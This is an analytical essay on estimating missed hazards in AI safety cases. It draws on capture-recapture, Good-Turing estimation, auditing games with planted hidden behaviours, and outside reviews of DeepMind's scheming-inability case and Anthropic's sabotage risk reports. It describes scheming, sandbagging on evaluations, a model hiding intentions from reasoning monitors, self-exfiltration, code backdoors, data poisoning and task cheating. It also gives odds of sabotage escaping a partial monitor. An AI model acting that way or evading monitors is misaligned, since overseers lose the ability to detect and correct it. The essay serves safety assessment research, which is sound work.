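Stanford questions eliminative inference, in which someone reaches a conclusion by ruling out its competitors. In the seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, Konstantinou (2022) quotes his condition that people can trust such an inference only if they are reasonably certain that they have considered all of the most "likely, plausible, or reasonable" alternatives. A developer who rules out every hazard on a list and concludes that the agent is safe relies on the same kind of inference.

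Stanford accepts that eliminative inference often works well. He objects mainly to its use for fundamental theories about parts of nature remote from everyday experience. An engineer trying to find out why an access key has stopped working can probably think of all the likely causes, because the problem is familiar. Engineers are much less familiar with how a new type of AI system might come to deceive its developers, and experience with other software may be a poor guide to the possibilities.

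Some philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, reply to worries like this that a merely possible rival is no reason to doubt a good theory, and that critics should produce an actual one. Stanford answers that the historical record makes unknown rivals probable as well as possible, though he concedes that this evidence is fallible. Konstantinou adds that scientists now work in a larger, better-connected community, and that it is unclear which alternatives are "likely" enough to matter.

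Kitcher's rule is also riskier for a company than for a physicist. A physicist who believes the wrong theory can change her mind when a better one appears, but a company may discover a hazard it missed only when it loses its customers' records.

Stanford and Dawid can both be right. A failed search is some evidence that nothing is missing, and the history of science suggests that searches for radically new ideas have had low power. Neither gives a figure for that power, but it can sometimes be estimated.

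### Estimating from two teams' lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, works the same way for lists of hazards.

Suppose the company's developers find 20 hazards and its security staff, working separately, find 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The security staff found half of the developers' hazards. If they also found half of all the hazards there are, their 15 imply a total of 30. In general:

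estimated total = (first team's hazards × second team's hazards) / hazards in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five are on neither. This estimate is rough. It would be about ten if the lists had shared eight hazards, and two if they had shared twelve.

The method assumes that the teams' successes are independent and that, for a given team, every hazard is equally easy to find. Similar teams break these assumptions. Suppose there are 60 hazards, 20 of them obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team will find 18 hazards and about 10 will be found by both, which gives an estimated total of about 32. The company would think it had missed about six hazards when it had missed about 34.

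The estimate will be too high if the developers find mostly coding faults and the security staff find mostly attacks, because their lists will have little in common.

The result also depends on what counts as the same hazard. With the warfarin groups' lists of 61 and 72 risks, the formula gives about 258 if only the SWIFT group's 17 full matches count, and about 157 if the 11 partial matches count too. Neither figure is a reliable count of the risks in that service. But an estimate this far above the number of known risks is a good reason to keep looking, especially if the teams were similar, since similarity usually makes the estimate too low.

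### The chance of a new kind of failure

A single series of tests can be used to estimate something else, the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Suppose the company runs its agent on 1,000 typical tasks and sorts the failures into kinds, with at most one per task. Some kinds occur dozens of times, and four occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of trials:

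chance of a new kind next time ≈ 4 / 1,000 = 0.4%

This works because a task picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being one of the four with a failure that appears nowhere else. That failure would look new to anyone who had seen only the other 999 tasks.

A chance of 0.4% is one in 250, so if the agent does 50 tasks a day, the company should expect a new kind of failure after about five days. If no kind occurs exactly once, the formula gives zero, but that doesn't mean the true chance is zero. Even if all 1,000 tasks went perfectly, the agent could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

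In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies this estimator to fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software to see what breaks. He treats the software as a rainforest and each kind of behaviour as a species. In his main example, he ran a fuzzer for a week on a code library that web browsers use to read images. Two inputs belong to the same species if they take the same path through the code and either both crash it or neither does.

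| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses another formula from ecology. If f₁ paths have appeared once and f₂ have appeared twice, about f₁² / 2f₂ remain unseen. After 24 hours this gives 95² / 84, or about 107.

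Böhme shows that the time since the last discovery is a poor guide to progress. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path. After 24 hours, it had gone only 31 seconds, although the estimated chance of finding a new path was about nine times lower than at 12 hours. Similarly, a security team that has found nothing for a week may just have been unlucky.

After the full week, the fuzzer had tried 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths and no crashes. Böhme also tested the estimates on six programs, with over eight months of fuzzing in total, and reports reasonably low bias. But his example gives some reason for caution. After one day, the fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths, and the formula predicted 107 more. It went on to find about 300, nearly three times as many.

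One possible reason is that the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already reached new code instead of sampling at random, so one discovery can lead to many others. Böhme explains another surprise the same way. The share of the library's code that the fuzzer had run jumped from about 71% to 83% in five minutes, when the forecast was 72%. People who look for hazards also follow up promising leads, so their discoveries may come in bursts too.

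Dijkstra said that testing could never show the absence of bugs. Böhme replies that it can show their absence "with a certain likelihood". If a fuzzer has found no crash, the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than the chance that it does something new. This holds only because Böhme counts a crash on a familiar path as a new species of behavior. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that two inputs of the same species can differ in whether they expose an error, so an analyst who sorted inputs only by path could miss a dangerous one.

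Böhme's reply also applies only to inputs that his fuzzer could generate. For the coding agent, a figure of 0.4% from 1,000 typical tasks applies only to more tasks of the same sort. It would not apply after the company gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new server. It also would not measure the risk from the outsider with the installation notes, who chooses an input because the agent will handle it badly.

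Neither Good-Turing nor capture-recapture accounts for severity. An untidy comment in the code and a leaked access key each count as one kind of failure. Suppose the agent has a one in a million chance per task of deleting every customer's data. That adds almost nothing to the 0.4%, and 1,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. But at a million tasks a year, the company should expect it to happen about once a year. The company could apply the formulas only to serious failures, but it would then have much less data, because it hopes to see very few.

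### Planted flaws

A company can measure the power of a search by planting flaws and counting how many the searchers find. If the security team finds seven out of ten planted flaws, the search's power is about 70%, the figure in the first calculation. If the team also finds 14 real flaws, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20 real flaws, of which about six remain.

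Ten flaws are too few to measure a team's power accurately. A team that finds seven of them could easily have a true power anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the chance of a missing hazard was 50% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to somewhere between 7% and 39%.

AI researchers use this method in auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others, the flaw was an aim of exploiting errors in reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 study, auditors limited to exchanging messages with the models could not tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

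Four teams are an even smaller sample than ten flaws, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the same audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator and had it examine 56 models. They made each model by planting one of 14 behaviours in one of four versions of the same language model. The behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

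Half of the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. To stop them confessing when asked, the researchers trained half of them to imitate discreet answers and the other half with a method that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. Some of the results were:

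| What the investigator could use | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the target's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

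An extra tool could make the investigator worse. Models with the "honesty" change often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these. Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviours but hurt with others. With them, the investigator spotted a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone, but spotted a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. The chance that a search finds a hazard therefore depends on the hazard, and a single average can hide this.

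The training method also made a large difference. The investigator did best against models that had learned from documents and then been trained to imitate discreet answers, succeeding with 51.3% of them on average across all the tools and 86.6% with the best tool. It did worst against models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. Its average success rate with these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

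If a real audit detected hidden flaws at these rates, and the chance of a flaw was 50% beforehand, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 12% at the 86.6% detection rate and about 44% at the 22.2% rate. An auditor of a real model would not know which rate applies, because nobody knows whether a flaw that arose by accident would be more like the easy cases or the hard ones.

Real audits might do worse than these rates suggest. The investigator was allowed ten guesses, and it never had to decide whether there was anything to find because it knew that every model had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that developed more diffusely. But they expect more work on the tools to improve the results, and a more capable investigator might use the tools better. Their main results come from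 a single underlying model.

Even with more models and better investigators, researchers could plant only flaws they have thought of. A high score shows that a search is good at finding flaws like those 14. When nobody has thought of a hazard, Stanford's worry applies to the people who set the test as well as those who take it.

### Counting the doubts removed

Safety engineers can also use eliminative argumentation, in which they state a claim, list the defeaters that could undermine it, and try to remove each one with evidence or a design change. They measure their confidence by how many defeaters they have removed, for example 18 out of 20.

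This is a sensible way to organise the work. Each defeater the engineers remove improves the argument, and a reviewer can see which ones are left. It also gives the engineers a reason to look for doubts, as Leveson wanted.

But the score depends on which defeaters the engineers thought to list. If they overlooked ten, they have removed only 18 out of 30, and they can't tell this from the score. They could also add 80 trivial doubts, dismiss them all and report 98 out of 100 without making the system any safer. And if one of the two remaining defeaters is that nobody can switch the agent off, it may matter more than all 18 they removed. The method is a form of eliminative inference, so it must meet Stanford's condition that the list includes every likely alternative.

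Engineers' records are often too poor to check whether a failed search means that few hazards remain. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers identify defeaters ad hoc and record them inconsistently. In one of their examples, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who found it and how, why it matters, which part of the system it affects and what risk remains after engineers have dealt with it.

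Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems, but this does not show whether the cards help engineers find more defeaters. Such cards could still supply some of the missing figures. If two reviewers worked separately and the cards recorded who found what, the company could apply capture-recapture to their defeaters. The cards would also show whether each defeater came from a systematic search or a chance remark in a meeting. If most came from chance remarks, the systematic search probably has low power.

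A recent worked example of a safety case treats the completeness claim itself as open to doubt. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software, and the main fear is that the agent will secretly pursue its own goals. The safety case follows Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 rather than eliminative argumentation, but it also contains a list of defeaters.

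Only one of the 18 defeaters on the list no longer applies, because the team replaced the argument it attacked. But the case is an unfinished draft, and Barrett and colleagues say that an open defeater shows where more work is needed, not that the case will fail. Several of the other 17 attack an argument that the agent lacks the ability to cause harm. The team plans to drop that argument and rely on safeguards instead.

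One open defeater for the claim "All residual risks identified" is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they go on using the agent, so nobody would think to check for these changes. Barrett and colleagues rate this defeater as highly severe and say that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. Other changes are easy to foresee. For example, after months of good code, engineers may approve the agent's work without reading it, and RobotCorp could plant faulty code to check whether they still notice.

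The team found its defeaters by testing the logic of the case, reviewing doubts others had raised, holding a group brainstorm and noting problems as it wrote. No second team compiled a separate list, so we can't use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many defeaters are missing. When the original team compared the case with outside literature, it found routes to harm that it had not listed at first, which is a reason to expect more but does not show how many.

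RobotCorp's safety claim expires after three months, and if the supplier replaces the model, the company must check the new one before letting it add code to the robots' software. These limits do not make the list of risks complete, but they give employees less time to change their habits before someone must review the claim, and by then some of the unforeseen changes may be visible.

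## What did outside reviewers find in published AI safety arguments?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety arguments about real models. Outside reviewers found routes to harm that the arguments had left out and tests that showed less than they seemed to. None of the reviewers concluded that a model was dangerous.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They based this on the model's abilities, without trying to show that it had good goals. A scheming model would need two abilities, they said, and this one lacked at least one of them. The first is stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is basic situational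 awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.

If H means that the model causes severe harm, S that it has enough stealth and A that it has enough situational awareness, the argument is:

1. If H, then S and A.
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore, not H.

This is a necessary-condition argument, and step 1 is its completeness claim. DeepMind supported step 1 for situational awareness by citing experts. For stealth, it compared the model with an employee, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. It supported step 2 with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

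*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

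Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, they noticed many of the problems in this first reading that they later spent weeks setting out. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. A developer might therefore learn a lot from asking several experienced outsiders to spend a few days reviewing a draft.

The reviewers' final list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing so many doubts about its own argument. But the reviewers had read those doubts before they compiled their list, so nobody can use the overlap to estimate how many defeaters both groups missed.

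### The reviewers' own routes to harm

Barrett and colleagues also worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, without assuming that it would need stealth and situational awareness. They described four kinds of route:

| Route | Does it need stealth or situational awareness? |
|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety tools, and a later model takes advantage | Probably situational awareness; stealth helps but is not generally necessary |
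| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems | Neither |
| A misaligned model causes the harm directly, for example by disabling safeguards | Some of both, but the software around the model can supply part of each |
| An employee's mistake, such as giving the model too much access, lets it cause harm | Neither, though both would help |

In one of their examples of an employee's mistake, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to those that customers use. The agent changes some settings, its summary sounds plausible, and the automated checks pass. A colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. With the new settings, normal variation in traffic sets off a chain of failures in Google's cloud service, which payment processors, airlines and hospitals depend on.

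Direct harm by a misaligned model is closest to what DeepMind had in mind, and the reviewers question how much ability a model would need to cause it. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. A deployed model may have memory, tools and instructions that describe the company's systems, so it would have less to work out. It might also cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, without being unusually good at hiding any of them.

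These routes are failure stories, and the reviewers judged their plausibility without measuring it. They called the three examples of employee mistakes moderately plausible unless the company added further safeguards. In one example, a researcher tests an agent in an environment that has unrestricted internet access by mistake. Similar incidents happened in 2026, when agents under test reached real outside systems. Those incidents show that the first part of the story can happen, but not that it would end in severe harm.

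### Does an accident refute a claim about scheming?

The reviewers looked for real events that contradicted step 1, and Barrett and colleagues describe two in detail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past ordinary controls and reached a system where it could do great damage, without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

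DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Only the CrowdStrike case meets it, since Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion, but one counterexample is enough.

The force of the CrowdStrike example depends on which claim it is meant to refute. In DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text repeatedly limits this to severe harm "via scheming". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a fair counterexample to that assumption, because if a person's faulty update can get through ordinary controls, so can an AI model's.

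The CrowdStrike accident removes some of the support for the narrower claim but cannot directly refute it, because an accident is not an example of scheming. DeepMind's reason for requiring top human-level stealth was the premise "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", which the accident shows is false as written. DeepMind could repair the premise by saying that people who *intend* severe harm cannot cause it under ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally stealthy.

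The CrowdStrike outage is weaker evidence against the repaired premise. A saboteur could have caused the same crashes by sending out the same update, and investigators might have taken it for a mistake. But software companies make an enormous number of changes, and few do nearly this much damage. A saboteur would have to find such a change deliberately and get it past the checks. That takes some skill, though perhaps not as much as the stealthiest humans have.

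The reviewers mention a more relevant case only in passing. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised trades that cost the bank billions. His case bears directly on the repaired premise because he acted deliberately and hid the trades under ordinary oversight. DeepMind could reply that he had top human-level stealth, which would be hard to disprove because its paper does not define that level precisely.

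The accidents therefore refute the claim about all severe harm, but the claim about scheming remains unproven. Barrett and colleagues recommend that DeepMind either narrow its main claim or add arguments that cover the other routes to severe harm. Narrowing the claim would be easier, but someone deciding whether to use the model would then need separate arguments about accidents and misuse.

The reviewers also found that the evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness was weaker than DeepMind suggested. DeepMind called this claim expert consensus and cited two papers. The reviewers said that one supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness but does not establish how much. The other also discusses failures that need none, such as a model exploiting errors in the way its developers score it.

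### What the tests showed

For each claim about the model's abilities, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the support as strong, moderate, weak, mixed or negative. They decided against assigning numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

Outside reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern, and the safety case depends on the claims about real use.

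The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests were informative: one in which the model had to cover up its own actions, and one in which it had to get forbidden content past a monitor.

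A model's failure on such narrow tests may prove little, because a model with dangerous situational awareness could often fail them too. Suppose a model with this ability would fail 60% of the time, and a model without it 95% of the time. A failure would then lower the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 39%.

The model might also recognise a test of situational awareness and fail on purpose to hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The result would look like evidence that it had none. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers say it gave no argument for ruling it out.

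### Three arguments against the case

Barrett and colleagues presented their main objections as three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that harm will occur.

The first counter-case is about the tests. The reviewers include the problems of sandbagging and narrow coverage, and add that DeepMind relied almost entirely on one type of evidence. They say that engineers responsible for systems capable of severe harm typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion, and that nobody can do this just by testing a system from the outside. No safety case that relied mainly on tests of a large language model could meet that standard, so failing to meet it is weak evidence of a flaw specific to DeepMind's case.

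In the second, the reviewers argued that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it. They wanted to know who reviews the model's work and who can stop it. They also doubted the comparison between AI models and employees, because a model can work faster than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

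The third counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company that makes it. Developers may update the model after testing it, or the testing software may have faults. Managers may weaken oversight to save money, and safety staff may lack the necessary training. The reviewers note that aircraft and medical device makers must provide evidence about their processes as well as their products.

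### A release decision or a research paper?

These objections assume that DeepMind used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it had. DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it played some part. But in its later safety framework, DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers say that they applied the standards for a deployment decision.

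Many of the reviewers' complaints are weaker if the paper was only research, because a research paper does not need a hazard log or a description of every team that will use the model. The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for departing from the format of a safety-case method it had never claimed to use. They praised the paper as unusually explicit about its structure and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

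The argument doesn't match the main claim, and it includes a false premise about human oversight. Both flaws matter either way, because other researchers may copy the argument. DeepMind could correct them without running another test.

### Anthropic's nine routes, then eight

In a report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) instead listed routes to catastrophe and argued that the risk from each was low. The report covers sabotage, which Anthropic defines as actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm in which people's malicious acts play a central part.

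| Route | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do slightly worse work across a lot of safety research |
| Targeted sabotage | Tamper with a few important experiments or systems |
| Code backdoors | Leave security flaws for later models to find |
| Data poisoning | Alter the training data of later models |
| Leaks (2025 only) | Publish Anthropic's confidential information |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to an outside server and keep running there |
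| Rogue internal deployment | Run without monitoring on Anthropic's own computers |
| Sabotage at other developers | Do similar things inside another AI company |
| Decision sabotage | Corrupt decisions inside a major government |

Anthropic does not claim that this list is complete. It calls the routes the "most salient" ones and covers all others in less than a page. It focuses on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where it thinks a model could do the most damage. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the summary of a talk by the report's lead author (Bowman, 2025) calls the nine routes "representative".

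If the nine routes are the most dangerous ones, each of the others is less dangerous, but there could still be many of them. If the nine are typical, the total risk depends on how many routes they represent. Either way, a reader can't treat the sum of nine low risks as the total risk.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because it describes the existing risk rather than arguing that the risk is below a level fixed in advance. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They could not agree on a precise probability, which makes this conclusion hard to test. For example, a critic who thought one route had a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe would not know whether that estimate contradicted the conclusion.

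The 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 drops leaks and keeps the other eight routes. In 2025, Anthropic had said that leaks were the route it was least able to rule out, and also the furthest from direct catastrophe. A leak would make the world more dangerous only by weakening Anthropic, and only if Anthropic's success makes catastrophe less likely. This indirect and conditional link to catastrophe is a plausible reason for dropping the route.

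The risk of leaks was hard to rule out because a single leak could do the damage. Many of Anthropic's other arguments rely on a saboteur having to act repeatedly or carry out a complicated plan, which gives staff a chance to notice. In a small test, Opus 4 found documents that seemed to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. Researchers ran 11 such scenarios ten times each, and the model never leaked anything. But even if all 110 runs were independent, a model that leaked 2.7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of leaking nothing in the test.

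### What METR found in 2025

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the completeness claim, which is that low risk on all nine routes indicates low sabotage risk overall. It also agreed that the risk was very low.

METR worked from Anthropic's list and does not report making its own. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list may miss the same routes the developer missed, as with the pruned fault trees. For a similar reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own analysis first.

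METR had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers. It read the full report, including passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. Anthropic's monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training had penalised the model for revealing them, it might have learned to leave them out.

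Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who read only the published argument could hardly have discovered this. METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing its employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review.

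METR's main objection was that a model might hide a bad goal without writing down a plan to do so, because training could make the concealment a habit. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. It also thought Anthropic had given too much weight to successful audits of models with planted flaws, because those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, and Anthropic might still miss a rarer or subtler one.

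Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with METR and with a second review by an internal Anthropic team. They said that the drafting and the reviews had led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and had supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

### Misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed

METR reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, because that was the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The March version removed several problems. For example, METR had objected that a central argument considered mainly how reinforcement learning (training by reward) might produce dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might produce them too.

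METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, again accepts both the list of routes and the conclusion that the risk is very low but not negligible, but it is less confident about the reasons for that conclusion. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain".

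One reason was that Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment had missed some minor misbehaviour. For example, while measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment for the two models and did not look for cheating in exactly the same way. METR inferred that other, similar behaviour might have gone undetected, and that some of it might be more serious.

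That inference seems reasonable, because a search that missed misbehaviour outsiders can find did not have 100% power. But nobody knows how much lower its power was, and a search that misses small faults might still find large ones. METR also suspected that the model could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. If so, good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

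METR thought Anthropic's arguments about diffuse sandbagging, data poisoning and government decisions all relied too much on the alignment assessment. If that assessment is wrong, all three arguments become weaker.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, the coding tool its staff use, from 10% to nearly 100%. Partial monitoring is much better at catching repeated sabotage than a single act. If the monitor checks a random 10% of sessions and always recognises sabotage, a model that commits sabotage in ten sessions has a 35% chance of escaping notice, while one that does so in a single session has a 90% chance.

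### Weeks without a major incident

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. This is sensible evidence about whether people should keep using the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release it. Anthropic's 2025 report had left out most post-release evidence so that the same analysis could apply to later models.

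A few uneventful weeks are also much better evidence about some routes than others. If a model were likely to copy itself to outside servers, somebody might well have noticed an attempt. But a backdoor in Anthropic's code, or poisoned training data, might have no effect until a later model appeared. The first weeks would look the same whether or not Opus 4.6 had left either behind, just as the Nimrod's early flights could not reveal the dangers of refuelling in the air.

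The review may not have been fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR also reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, but says that none of its main conclusions depended on the missing information. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. Still, even an unused veto can put pressure on a reviewer, and in future reviews METR wants the developer to be able to remove only sensitive information.

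### The missing possibility in the research argument

In February 2026, Anthropic published a broader risk report focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In one section, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed that section in May 2026 and found that Anthropic had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

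For example, suppose an AI system did half the work on every research project almost instantly, and people did the other half at their usual speed. Each project would take half as long, although nobody had fully automated research. A company that asked only whether its model could replace researchers would answer "no" and overlook the faster pace.

The section also relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had criticised a similar use of a staff survey in its review of the sabotage report. Anthropic had said that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible,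 but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. But it accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

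METR was right to judge the argument and its conclusion separately. But Anthropic cannot simply reuse METR's extra evidence for a more capable model, because that evidence concerns what Opus 4.6 failed to do. The company will need new tests and an argument that allows for partial automation before it releases such a model.

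## How should a decision allow for hazards that nobody has listed?

Managers deciding whether to release the coding agent will almost never be certain that they have listed every hazard, and if they waited for certainty they would release almost nothing. They can still raise their risk estimate to allow for unlisted hazards, ask someone to argue that the agent will fail, and release it in a way that limits the damage from an unexpected failure.

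### Leaving a margin

NASA's contractors routinely have to leave a margin for a spacecraft's cost and weight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016), which NASA funded, proposes a similar margin for the chance of losing a spacecraft or its crew. This margin covers hazards that nobody has listed and listed hazards that people have underestimated.

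The calculation starts with a threshold, T, which is the highest total risk the decision-maker will accept when the system first enters service. Analysts then estimate m, the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk. The system passes only if:

known risk ≤ T / (1 + m)

Suppose the company will accept at most a 1% chance of serious harm from its coding agent this year, and sets m at 4, so it assumes that unlisted routes to harm carry four times the risk of the known ones. The known routes can then contribute at most 0.2%, which leaves 0.8% for the unlisted ones. If the known routes add up to 0.5%, the estimated total is 2.5%, and the agent exceeds the limit. Managers who left no margin for unlisted routes would have compared 0.5% with 1% and approved the agent.

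Benjamin and colleagues suggest values for m based mainly on the history of rockets:

| m | Example of conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | The Shuttle and several rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | A new system with familiar technology, little time pressure, open management, and safety ahead of cost and schedule | Early Delta rockets |
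| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but open management and safety ahead of cost and schedule | The early Shuttle, if it had already had the improvements NASA made after losing Columbia |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with hierarchical management and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The early Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond the organisation's experience, extreme time pressure, very hierarchical management, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

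The technology and the time pressure are much the same at 2 and at 4. The margin doubles because of how the organisation is run.

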